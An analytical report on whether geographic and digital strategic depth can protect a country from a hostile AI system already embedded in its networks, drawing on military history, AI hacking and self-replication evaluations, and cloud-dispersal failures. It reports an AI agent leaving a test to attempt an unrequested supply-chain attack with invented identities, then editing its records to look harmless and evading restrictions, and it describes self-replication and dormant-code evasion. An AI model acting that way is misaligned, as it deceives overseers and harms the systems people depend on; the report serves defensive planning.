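# Strategic depth against an AI adversary inside the defender's own infrastructure

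## How distance bought time in earlier wars

Strategic depth is the distance between the front and a country's vital centres, such as its capital, large cities and main industrial districts, and the time this distance gives the country to respond. A country with depth can lose ground at the start of a war and keep fighting. Its army falls back, its government calls up reserves, and its factories keep making weapons while the invader advances. Russia in 1812 and the Soviet Union in 1941 are the usual examples. Israel, 14 km wide at the narrowest point of its pre-1967 borders, is the usual counterexample, and its leaders have relied on deterrence and on striking first to compensate for its lack of depth.

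An artificial intelligence (AI) system that had already spread through a country's computer networks would have no distance to cover. How much a large country would lose by this depends on how distance helped defenders in earlier wars. An invading army needed time to cross the ground, it weakened as its supply lines lengthened, and industry beyond its reach kept producing. These three advantages of depth occurred together in most wars, but an attacker could remove one without removing the others.

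### Why an advancing army weakens

The best-known explanation comes from *On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. An attacker has to occupy the country it takes and guard the roads behind it, while losing soldiers to battle and sickness. Its depots fall further behind, sieges tie down troops, effort slackens, and allies drop out. A few attacks force a peace before any of this matters. Most weaken until they reach what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where the remaining forces are just enough to hold a defensive position and wait for a settlement. An army that goes further risks a counterattack, usually more violent than the original attack. Its commander may not notice passing the point, because comparing the strength of two armies in the field is largely guesswork. Clausewitz accepted that the defender might weaken faster than the attacker, but he thought this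 rare.

Napoleon's invasion of Russia is an extreme example of this process. Hudson Institute's *New Dimensions of Strategic Depth* reports that more than 400,000 men marched in and about 10,000 came back, and that the Russians never gave Napoleon the decisive battle he wanted.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding drew the same idea as a diagram, the loss-of-strength gradient. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016) explain it in *Risk Distance* using two countries, A and B, at opposite ends of a straight line. Each country is strongest at home, and its usable strength falls the farther it sends its forces. At some point along the line, their strengths are equal. On B's side of that point, B is stronger, even if it is the weaker country overall.

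Suppose the two countries' capitals are 1,000 km apart. A has 100 units of strength at home, B has 60, and each loses 0.1 units per kilometre from home. They are equal 700 km from A, where each can muster 30 units, so B is stronger over the last 300 km before its capital. If the loss halves to 0.05 units, the point of equality moves to 900 km from A, and B's safe zone shrinks to 100 km. At any loss below 0.04 units, A is stronger everywhere, including at B's capital. In general, if the home strengths are A and B, the distance is L and the loss per kilometre is g, the point of equality lies L/2 + (A − B)/(2g) from A. A smaller g always favours the stronger side. In *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, Buhaug (2010) notes that, at the extreme, the theory predicts that a defender weaker at home than the force an aggressor can project there should give in without a fight.

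Boulding was thinking about the Cold War when he supposed that the United States would improve its position more by stationing forces in Europe than by adding to its total power, because forces already there would not be weakened by the journey. He later thought that cheaper transport and long-range missiles were flattening the loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which a force weakens with distance.

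The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1968), in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, denied that strength had ever simply fallen with distance, citing logistics studies of several possible wars. On the border between Thailand and Laos, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. Fighting the Korean War 2,000 miles further from home would have added less than 0.3 percent to its annual cost. The last stretch limited both sides, because its harbours, roads and railways could handle only a fraction of what long-distance transport could bring.

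Wohlstetter's objection to the straight line in Boulding's diagram is a good one, but it does less to weaken the case for strategic depth. He was writing about distant wars that a rich country supplies by sea and air. An army advancing overland extends its own supply bottleneck, because it must repair and guard every kilometre it captures. But he was right that distance itself hinders an attacker rather little. Distance protected defenders in the classic invasions because it was full of broken bridges, bad roads and hostile territory, which hinder an attacker a great deal.

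### From kilometres to days

Time gained is the delay between the start of an attack and the loss of the defender's ability to resist. For an invasion by land, a first estimate takes one division:

time gained = distance ÷ rate of advance

If the vital centres lie 1,000 km behind the border and the invader covers 20 km a day, the defender has 50 days. That pace is realistic for a very fast army. *Barbarossa Derailed*, a history of the fighting around Smolensk in 1941, records that the main German army group covered roughly 500 km in its first 25 days in the Soviet Union.

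Engines have sped up advances less than one might expect. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy found that daily advances grew from about 17 km in Napoleon's time to about 26 km in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. But averages over whole campaigns hardly changed in 200 years, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy's Combat Advance Rate Verities* (2016). Resistance matters far more. The Dupuy Institute's *Advance Rates in Combat* (2023) gives an average of 4.54 km a day for 173 division-level engagements in Eastern Europe in 1943, and 1.81 km a day for 271 in Western Europe between 1943 and 1945. At 4.54 km a day, an attacker would take 220 days to advance 1,000 km. Single engagements are a poor basis for forecasting a campaign, but the difference between these averages shows how much the time a defender gains depends on the attacker's rate of advance.

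The German advance slowed sharply later in the same campaign. From Smolensk, which the Germans took on 16 July, Moscow was only 300 km further. At their opening pace they would have arrived by the end of the month, but in early December they were still outside the city, having averaged little more than 2 km a day since Smolensk. Some of the delay arose because they chose to spend weeks on other objectives, including Kiev. The rest came from exhaustion and Soviet resistance. The weakening that Clausewitz described therefore slows the advance over time, and a defender who divides the distance by the speed of the first month will underestimate the time available.

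The time gained through depth helps only if the defender can use it to restore control and bring in new forces and production. Depth saves a country if it gains more time than these tasks take and if enough industry survives to equip the new forces.

The Soviet Union narrowly passed this test. Harrison (2009) recounts in *Industry and the Economy* that its war plans had provided only for defence at the frontier, but that the government began moving factories out of the Germans' path within days of the invasion. By the end of 1941 it had moved more than 1,500 enterprises, nearly half of them to the Urals. Even so, Harrison judges that in 1942 the war effort could have lasted only a few more months, and credits the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and growing foreign aid with rescuing it.

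The time needed to restart production varied greatly between plants. The Khar'kov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, almost exactly the 50 days of the example above. Other factories still stood idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. People had to move as well as machines, and *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* puts the number of evacuees at between 17 and 25 million. Effort could shorten the wait. Harrison reports that installing a heavy press for tank parts at Cheliabinsk in the Urals took four to six months in peacetime, but the workers put up camp beds beside it and had it running within two weeks.

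Poland had neither the time nor the industry it needed in 1939. According to the US War Department study *Digests and Lessons of Recent Military Operations* (1942), Poland mobilised late for fear of provoking Germany, German attacks on the railways delayed the rest of the call-up, and the Polish armies ceased to exist within 20 days of fighting. The US Army history *Poland's Position and Germany's Preparations for the Attack* adds that German bombers could reach every part of the country, a new industrial district in the interior was far from finished, and the army could not replace captured stocks of ammunition and fuel from current production.

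Poland was large enough for its army to fall back to a line of rivers in the middle of the country. But withdrawing there at once would have meant giving up two-thirds of its fuel and mineral resources without a fight, which the War Department study gives as one reason the army deployed so far forward. A country gains no depth from territory that its army can reach only by abandoning resources the country can't do without.

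### An attacker with no ground to cross

All of this assumes an attacker who starts outside. Before open conflict begins, an embedded adversary already has access to systems the defender relies on. Human attackers have achieved this. Chinese state hackers have spent years gaining footholds in American communications, energy and water systems, as the Hudson Institute commentary notes. This report considers an AI system in that position, a case that rests on assumptions that need to be stated.

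The system is capable, hostile and widely present. It can find weaknesses in software, exploit them and operate the affected machines at least as well as a skilled human team, and in many places at once. It works to take away the defender's ability to resist, whoever or whatever gave it that aim. It has access to many networks, data centres and suppliers before anyone raises the alarm. The interesting cases are those in which it controls much of the infrastructure but not all of it, since total control would leave no defence to plan.

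No AI system is known to have held a hostile position inside a defender's own infrastructure, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from state hacking campaigns, industrial cyberattacks, wars, tests of what AI systems can do, exercises and planning studies, each of which is relevant to only part of the case. For instance, a hacking campaign can show how long an intruder goes unnoticed in a power company's network, but it provides little evidence of what an intruder that operates around the clock would do with the access.

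Describing where such an adversary could and could not be requires three computing terms. The first, operational technology (OT), means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines, valves and production lines. An intruder in OT can stop a water supply or wreck a turbine, whereas an intruder in an office computer can steal or destroy documents.

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where a provider runs its customers' computing. A hospital, a railway and a ministry may all rent computing from the same region instead of keeping their own machines. If the region fails, all three can lose service at once, however far they are from one another or from any front line.

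An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. A command sent over the internet cannot reach an air-gapped computer, so somebody has to carry it in on a memory stick or inside a new piece of equipment.

Distance causes almost no delay within connected systems. A signal in an optical fibre travels 1,000 km in about five thousandths of a second, while the army in the example took 50 days. Wohlstetter anticipated this in 1968, when he observed that satellites had made the distance between two ground stations unimportant. In Boulding's terms, an embedded adversary is a force already stationed in the defender's capital, so distance does not weaken it. Clausewitz's rare exception could also become normal, because an attacker inside the defender's logistics may be able to weaken the defence faster than it exhausts itself. An army crossing a border alerts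 the defender that an attack has begun, but an intruder may give no warning and can hold its access for months before using it.

An AI system with access to a country's networks does not yet control the country. It also depends on electricity and working computers, and a factory that no network reaches may be as far out of its reach as the Urals were for the German army. Can a defender still gain time, wear the attacker down and keep industry out of reach when the attacker has no ground to cross?

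## How an adversary gets inside infrastructure and what it can do there

Even with no ground to cross, an attacker has to get into the systems a country relies on, take control of them, and use that control to cause harm that the country cannot quickly repair. Each step takes time and can fail.

### Four ways in

The most familiar route is to break into a network from outside, through a software flaw, a stolen password, or a message that tricks an employee. This often takes little skill. Attackers hit hundreds of American water systems in the summer of 2026, and Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet and had either a default password or none. Owners often don't know what equipment they need to protect. A government watchdog found that only 7 of 22 federal civilian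 agencies had fully met a White House requirement to list their connected devices, including operational technology (OT). The lists were due in September 2024.

Cloud providers rent computing to customers they never meet. An AI system with money or a stolen account could run copies of itself in the same data centres that the defender's hospitals and ministries use. Renting would put the adversary close to its targets but not inside them, because the provider's software keeps customers apart. Seizing another customer's account or the provider's management systems would give it much more access. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, split self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining resources and setting up a copy of a model on new machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic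 model from early 2025, was more likely than not to succeed within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

An attacker that tampers with a supplier's product or update gets past defences that would stop a direct attack, because the defender itself installs the altered code. One altered product can also reach every site that uses it.

In July 2026 an AI agent attempted a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated networks as targets for hacking tests, and ran seven models 122 times. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* recounts that one agent went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real, public software project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented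 identities and tried to persuade a human reviewer to approve the change. The reviewer recognised the code as harmful and rejected it. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The defender may also install the adversary as a useful service. Governments already give AI models this kind of access for good reasons. Over two weeks, AISI had several leading models search a test copy of its cloud research platform for configuration mistakes. The models found several real ones, which AISI staff then fixed. Nothing suggests that these models misbehaved, but a model doing that job has to see how the platform fits together and where it is weak. A hostile model given the same job would not need to break in, and most security tools would detect little because they look for unauthorised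 activity. The defender would at least know where it had installed the service and could switch it off, whereas it would have to hunt for an intruder.

### Presence, control and damage

Any of these routes can give an attacker presence, meaning it can run somewhere in the defender's systems, read some of what passes through them, and wait. Control is the ability to make a system follow the attacker's commands instead of its operators'. In an office network that means having administrator rights, and in OT it means sending commands that pumps and circuit breakers carry out. Lasting physical damage means equipment still does not work after the defender removes the attacker.

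An attacker's presence takes no time from the defender until the attacker uses it. Control can shorten the time the defender gains, because a country loses its ability to resist sooner when its power and railways stop together. Damage lengthens the time the defender needs. Staff can often take back a pump within hours by working it by hand, but they may wait many months for a new turbine.

An intruder inside a company's network still has difficulty taking control of the machinery, because the computers it reaches first are seldom the ones that run the equipment. Well-run companies keep the two kinds of computer separate. An intruder that reaches the control computers finds equipment of many makes and ages, arranged differently at every site, and has to learn what each valve does before it can do anything useful with it. It then has to keep control while people in the building try to take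 the plant back.

AI systems have met the same difficulty in simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, which no model had then solved. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later solved the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. These scores are good evidence that the difficulty of OT no longer stops the best models, but they are a poor measure of how much harder OT is, because the two simulations differ in more than the machinery they imitate.

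Damaging equipment is harder still. Dangerous machines usually have protection that no computer controls, such as relief valves, fuses and mechanical cut-outs. An attacker has to misuse the machine in a way these devices do not stop, which takes engineering knowledge of that particular equipment. Engineers showed this was possible in a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, where they wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands to its circuit breakers. But they had chosen the generator themselves, and nobody was trying to stop them.

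### What human intruders have done

The closest human precedent for an embedded adversary is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state. Engelsberg Ideas' *The importance of strategic depth* lists communications, energy, transport, water and sewage systems throughout the United States among its targets. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They judged that it was positioning itself in office networks so that, in a crisis or war, it could move to operational technology (OT) and disrupt it. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the hackers were ready "to cause real-world harm to American citizens and communities" whenever China decided to strike. China denies any involvement.

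The Engelsberg essay describes this as China's own strategic depth inside the United States. That reverses the usual meaning of the term, but it fits because the group gained time to prepare on the defender's territory. In this report's terms, Volt Typhoon achieved presence and apparently wanted the option of control. There is no public record of the group using its access to shut anything down, so nobody knows how many of its footholds would have worked in an attack. Some would surely have failed, since companies replace equipment and change passwords even when they haven't detected an intruder.

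In August 2026 the FBI and the US Department of Justice disrupted another China-backed hacking operation. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a years-long campaign against several federal agencies and critical industries. The hackers worked through hijacked internet-connected devices, and the authorities seized internet domains linked to the operation. Seizing domains takes away tools the attackers depend on, but it does not by itself remove the attackers from networks they have already entered.

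The attacks on American water systems during the US war with Iran went a step further by targeting operating technology (OT). McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that in late July attackers targeted the OT of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. By early August, officials had reports of attacks from at least a dozen states and suspected that hackers backed by Iran were responsible, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, attributes the attacks to Iran outright and says they were months in the making.

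The known harm was small. Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026) reports that officials said water supplies remained safe, although this was on 1 August, when the count was seven states. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so even several hundred is well under 1 percent of them. The attackers seem to have reached the easiest targets. This is encouraging about a wartime enemy with months to prepare, but less so about an attacker that could give every system its full attention.

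### What AI systems can do now

Such an attacker would need to spread and work without human help. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether current models can do this. They gave a model one written instruction to break into a server, obtain its login details, and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the program that lets the copy act. The model received no further help, and a run succeeded if the new copy responded to requests.

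Qwen3.6-27B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33 percent), excluding runs in which it refused the task. It needed only one data-centre graphics processor. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47. Palisade also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which cannot access their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. OpenAI's rose from zero for GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4.

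Breaking in was easier than finding the model files to copy. The larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 64 percent of its runs, but it went on to find the files in only 26 percent.

The researchers then let copies make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. The American copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or less than an hour per step.

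Palisade deliberately made the targets easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no further defences, and each machine already held the address of the next, so the model never had to look for a target. Every server also had a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, which few computers in a waterworks or a railway control room have. In a separate laboratory version, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 percent at the first step to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If those rates were independent and no copy could try again, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. But copies can easily try again, so low success rates would slow the spread of such a system more than prevent it.

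Real companies defend their networks better than this. In late 2026 AISI tested models against a better-defended network called Zero Energy, and it published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find, as it had in its earlier simulations.

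Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and a technical fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over 5 hours. Beyond repeating known methods, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its simulations.

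The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching and responding. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break through other defences to reach, although they had no login details. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits: AISI had to disable one of the Windows protections for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

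The extra access spoils the test as a measure of how well models break in from outside. This matters much less for an embedded adversary, which already has a foothold by definition. Zero Energy did measure fairly well whether a model can go from a foothold to full control of an office network, and the two Astra models did this every time. The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation because, as Thesis9 points out, the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage.

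*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws and averaged a 100 percent success rate on simulated network attacks. It averaged 52 percent on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", a rating it reserves for models that can, without human help, exploit new flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating, but Irregular's finding is a reason not to infer too much from it. The best public models can take over a respectable company network that nobody is monitoring. They have become much better at attacking in the past year but,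 in the one available comparison, hardly better at hiding.

### Whether computers can exert force

In *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power* (2013), the strategist Colin Gray argued that hacking would matter mostly as a help to armies, navies and air forces, and that stories of a country brought down by hacking alone were not persuasive. He reasoned that networked computers handle information and cannot directly generate physical force, that war involves much more than information, and that armies have always fought in relative ignorance. A country would lose some of its networks in a war, but would "repair, recover, and fight on". Because people build computer networks, they can rebuild them differently, so an attack that works once should not work twice.

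Gray noted that no cyber war had yet taken place, so there was little evidence for or against the argument. The water attacks of 2026 fit it well. An enemy at war with the United States spent months preparing and hit systems in at least a dozen states, but no one has reported that the attacks changed anything important.

Gray's claim about force is weaker than it looks, however, because so much depends on the word "directly". The claim is true of a computer on a desk but makes little practical difference once the computer runs a machine. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered three years before Gray wrote, wrecked an estimated 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by changing the speed at which they spun. The centrifuges' own motors supplied the force. A dam or a gas pipeline also holds a great deal of energy, and whoever controls its valves decides when to release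 it.

An adversary that took over armed drones could use force directly. The Engelsberg essay cites Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers, in which drones launched from cargo containers hit targets deep inside a country known for its strategic depth. People had to build those drones and smuggle them in, but the defender's own drones would already be in place. Robots would let the adversary do physical tasks that software alone can't, such as turning a hand-operated valve, replacing a cable or blocking a door.

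For now, drones are mostly charged, armed and repaired by people. Unlike an invading army, which brings its own weapons, an embedded adversary can therefore use only the machines that the defender has connected, fuelled and armed, and this puts an upper limit on its force. The defender can lower that limit by choosing not to connect some machines, which fits Gray's view of cyberspace as a built environment that is largely what people choose to make it.

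Gray's confidence in recovery is harder to defend. The claim that an attack should not work twice was reasonable when a new one took skilled people months to prepare. But the Astra models found their own way through Zero Energy, typically in less than two days and for a few hundred dollars, so a defender who closes one hole may face a different attack the next day. Recovery also depends on repair crews being able to trust their own computers and telephones, and an embedded adversary puts that trust in doubt. Gray was probably right that a single cyberattack would not defeat a large country, but this does not rule out defeat by an attacker that keeps striking while the country tries to repair itself.

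### How much warning to expect

A defender who discovers the adversary before it strikes gains time that a formula based on distance would not count. Recorded times to detection range from two minutes to more than five years.

The shortest response times come from an exercise in which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sent its own team of hackers against two organisations at once. It published the results in August 2026. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) identifies one organisation as a water operator and the other as a government body. *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that the water operator's staff noticed the first malicious program and cut the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The government body never reacted, because thousands of false alarms had buried the real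 ones. The attackers eventually read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

Accounts differ on how much the water operator's speed helped. Starks reports that it stopped those attempts from going further, while IntelFusions reports that CISA's team took over the main Windows network and reached the most sensitive systems at both organisations. Both can be true if the team got further by another route or at another time, in which case responding within minutes did not keep the team out.

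The AISI incident of July 2026 is the only one of these cases in which the intruder was an AI agent. Its unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI, whose job is to watch AI agents, didn't notice until 28 July. By then the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's monitoring raised the alarm only after the agent did something conspicuous, using an anonymity network to get around restrictions. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the affected systems within about an hour.

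Ordinary break-ins last somewhat longer. The security company Mandiant reported a median of 11 days between entry and discovery for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. Criminals who want a ransom shorten that figure because they announce themselves. State hackers preparing for a future war have no reason to reveal themselves, and their intrusions in the cases above lasted for years. All these figures also leave out intruders nobody has found, so the true average must be longer.

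An adversary present in many networks is likely to be discovered in at least one of them. Suppose it is in ten separate networks and has a 52 percent chance of staying hidden in each, a figure borrowed from Irregular's score for evasion. If the chances were independent, it would stay hidden in all ten only about once in 700 times. With a hundred networks, discovery somewhere would be practically certain. These estimates are rough, since the score comes from set tasks and one good method of hiding might work everywhere. They also assume that somebody acts on the alarm, which the government body in CISA's exercise did not do. A good time to catch the adversary is when it tries to move from office computers into OT, because it has to explore equipment where there is normally very little new activity.

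Finding the adversary in one place does not reveal where else it is, and may trigger an attack. An adversary that learns it has been discovered has a reason to strike at once, before the defender can close its other footholds, so the attack could begin almost as soon as the defender has any warning. The first sign might also be a single odd alert at one waterworks, possibly years after the adversary arrived. It is therefore prudent to plan for no warning and to gain time from whatever slows the adversary after the attack begins.

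## What distance and dispersal still protect against

Distance slows an embedded adversary only when it has to move something physical. Its commands reach any part of a large country almost at once, and *Battlefield Geometry in our Digital Age* (Allardice and Topic, 2017) concluded that distance in cyberspace "is generally not a factor or limitation". But a truck sent by the adversary still needs about 14 hours to cover 1,000 km at 70 km/h. Depth gave a defender three advantages against an army: the enemy had a long march, it weakened along the way, and the defender's industry was beyond its reach. Some of these advantages therefore survive better than others against an embedded adversary.

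### What remains of the three advantages

An adversary that wants to hold a power station, not just switch it off, needs soldiers, robots or hired people at the site, and the time they take to get there still protects the defender. But if the adversary takes over robots already in the country, that time depends on how far the nearest robot is from the power station, and the distance from the border hardly matters.

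The distance that delays an invading army can also slow recovery from an intrusion. Repair crews and spare parts travel by road, so a large country with widely scattered sites may be worse off than a small one. An intruder could disable a hundred pumping stations in a morning, and engineers would then have to drive to each of them.

Distance hardly strains the supply lines of a network attack, because the intruder runs on the defender's own computers and electricity. Intruders do slow down when they meet equipment they have not studied, but that equipment can be in the next room as easily as across the country.

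Remote industry is safe only if no network reaches it. If a supplier maintains its machines over the internet, a factory in the Urals today is as exposed as one in Moscow.

Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Depth Reimagined* (2025) argues more broadly that long-range weapons, drones and cyber operations have together removed the safety geography once gave, and that leaders must now decide within minutes or hours. This claim is too sweeping for armies, which still advance slowly. It also groups together weapons with different limits. A missile has a maximum range, somebody has to aim it at a known place, and firing it uses it up, while an intruder in a network has none of these limits. Dispersing valuable assets is a good defense against missiles, and much of the recent writing on digital depth addresses that threat.

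### The case for spreading out

*Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) makes the fullest case for dispersal. Blake Herzinger is Microsoft's defence and national security policy lead for Asia, and he discloses a direct commercial interest in governments adopting large commercial clouds. He uses "digital strategic depth" to mean a state's ability to maintain and rebuild its military, governmental and economic power during disruptions to its digital infrastructure.

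He divides this ability into three parts. Dispersion means spreading data and computing across many places and legal jurisdictions. Elasticity is the technical ability to shift work to other data centres when some fail. Optionality means avoiding dependence on any single point of failure, including a single supplier.

Herzinger argues that a single national data centre is a fixed target, however well a country defends it. Accidental fires at South Korean data centres in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services. Many governments would rather build one national centre and keep everything in it, but Herzinger prefers the approach of a planned American military programme, the Unified Cloud Marketplace, which would require providers to keep several data centres at least 400 miles (about 640 km) apart and on separate power grids.

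Ukraine is his best example. It gained depth beyond its own territory by storing government data and its most important military applications in clouds abroad, where Russian missiles could not hit them without widening the war. DELTA, one of Ukraine's main military systems, combines tens of terabytes of data a day from drones, satellites and other sources into a picture of the battlefield. Estonia, which has almost no territorial depth, gained depth in a similar way by keeping copies of state data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg.

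Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026 tested dispersal more severely. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, divides each cloud region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power supply. The zones are up to about 100 km apart, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. At that distance, one fire, flood or earthquake should not hit two zones, and data can still be copied between them within milliseconds.

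On 1 March, customers began to report outages in two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), after Iranian missiles and drones struck targets in and around Dubai, according to 404 Media. AWS confirmed that two of its data centres in the UAE had taken direct hits and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's digital platform and mobile app went down, which the bank attributed to a regional IT disruption, The Stack reported.

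Standard cloud redundancy assumed that a region might lose one zone at a time. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that it failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. The loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. According to Tom's Hardware, AWS urged its UAE customers to move whatever they could still reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups.

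Six months later, on 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It added that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS has an interest in presenting the outcome well, and "most" excludes an unknown number of customers who lost data for good.

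Herzinger concludes that dispersal worked under fire, and he is largely right, provided that the copies are far enough apart. Keeping them a hundred kilometres apart protected customers from floods but not from a country firing at the whole area, while a copy outside the war zone survived. Some countries' laws make it harder to keep copies abroad by requiring certain data to stay within their borders. Herzinger wants governments to rely more on encryption and access controls instead.

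A second site is not enough if nobody has practised moving to it. Allardice and Topic found that organisations often count on a backup system they have never exercised, and discover only when they try it that it can't do what they need. The Gulf customers at least knew what had hit them and had no reason to suspect that the copies elsewhere were also damaged.

### Why separate sites can fail together

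An intruder in a cloud provider's management software can delete a customer's data in both Bahrain and Ireland without having to find and attack each data centre, because it can use the same controls that the provider's staff use to run all of them. A system that copies every change between data centres within milliseconds also copies every deletion. A hospital that restores its records from a backup in another country may also restore the intruder's program.

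AWS guards against faults in shared software by updating the zones in a region at different times, so that engineers can notice a bad update in the first zone before it reaches the others. This works well for faults that appear quickly. An adversary could evade this safeguard by writing code that does nothing until every zone has installed it.

Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables many separate sites because they share a component, supplier or login system. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that common causes can undo the benefit of redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of the problem since 1975. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes how analysts look for groups of components that are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Of these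 similarities, physical distance reduces only the one in environment.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much this matters:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of sites, p is the probability that any one of them fails, and β is the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all the sites. The first term is the chance that a common cause makes every site fail at once, and the second is the chance that every site fails for its own separate reasons.

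If five data centres each have a 10 percent chance of failing during a crisis and their failures are independent, β is zero and the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If one failure in five has a common cause that disables every centre, β is 0.2. The chance of losing all five to a common cause is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, while the chance of losing them all to independent failures is only about 0.000003. The total chance of losing all five is about one in 50, which is 2,000 times as high as when all failures are independent.

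Building more than three data centres barely reduces the chance of total failure. With β at 0.2, that chance is 2.6 percent for two sites, 2.05 percent for three, and 2.0 percent for five or fifty. A defender with three sites gains far more by making them less alike than by adding another, since halving β to 0.1 halves the risk.

The numbers are illustrative, and the formula is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every site. It also suits accidents better than attacks, because engineers estimate β from past failures in which nobody was looking for the shared component. An intelligent adversary would look for it first, so the true β for an attack is probably higher than any estimate based on accidents. If one stolen administrator account gives control of all five sites and is the only realistic way in, β is close to 1 and five sites are no safer than one.

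By this reasoning, optionality is the part of Herzinger's proposal that helps most against an intruder. A government lowers β by keeping copies with two providers, each with its own software and administrators, but not by adding another data centre from the same provider. Herzinger also recommends describing whole systems in code so that staff can wipe them and rebuild them quickly elsewhere, which helps as long as the intruder has not altered the code. Providers also offer clouds that can run disconnected from their other systems.

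Extra copies, however, make secrets easier to steal, because an intruder needs to get into only one of them. If five independent sites each have a 10 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is 41 percent. Herzinger's answer is to encrypt the data. This protects stored records well if only the government holds the keys, but a running program normally has to decrypt data before using it.

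Ukraine's move abroad greatly reduced the danger from missiles and gave the state help from large companies' security teams. It also made the state depend on software that those companies run for customers all over the world. This was clearly a good choice against Russia in wartime, but it would be much more doubtful against an adversary already inside the provider.
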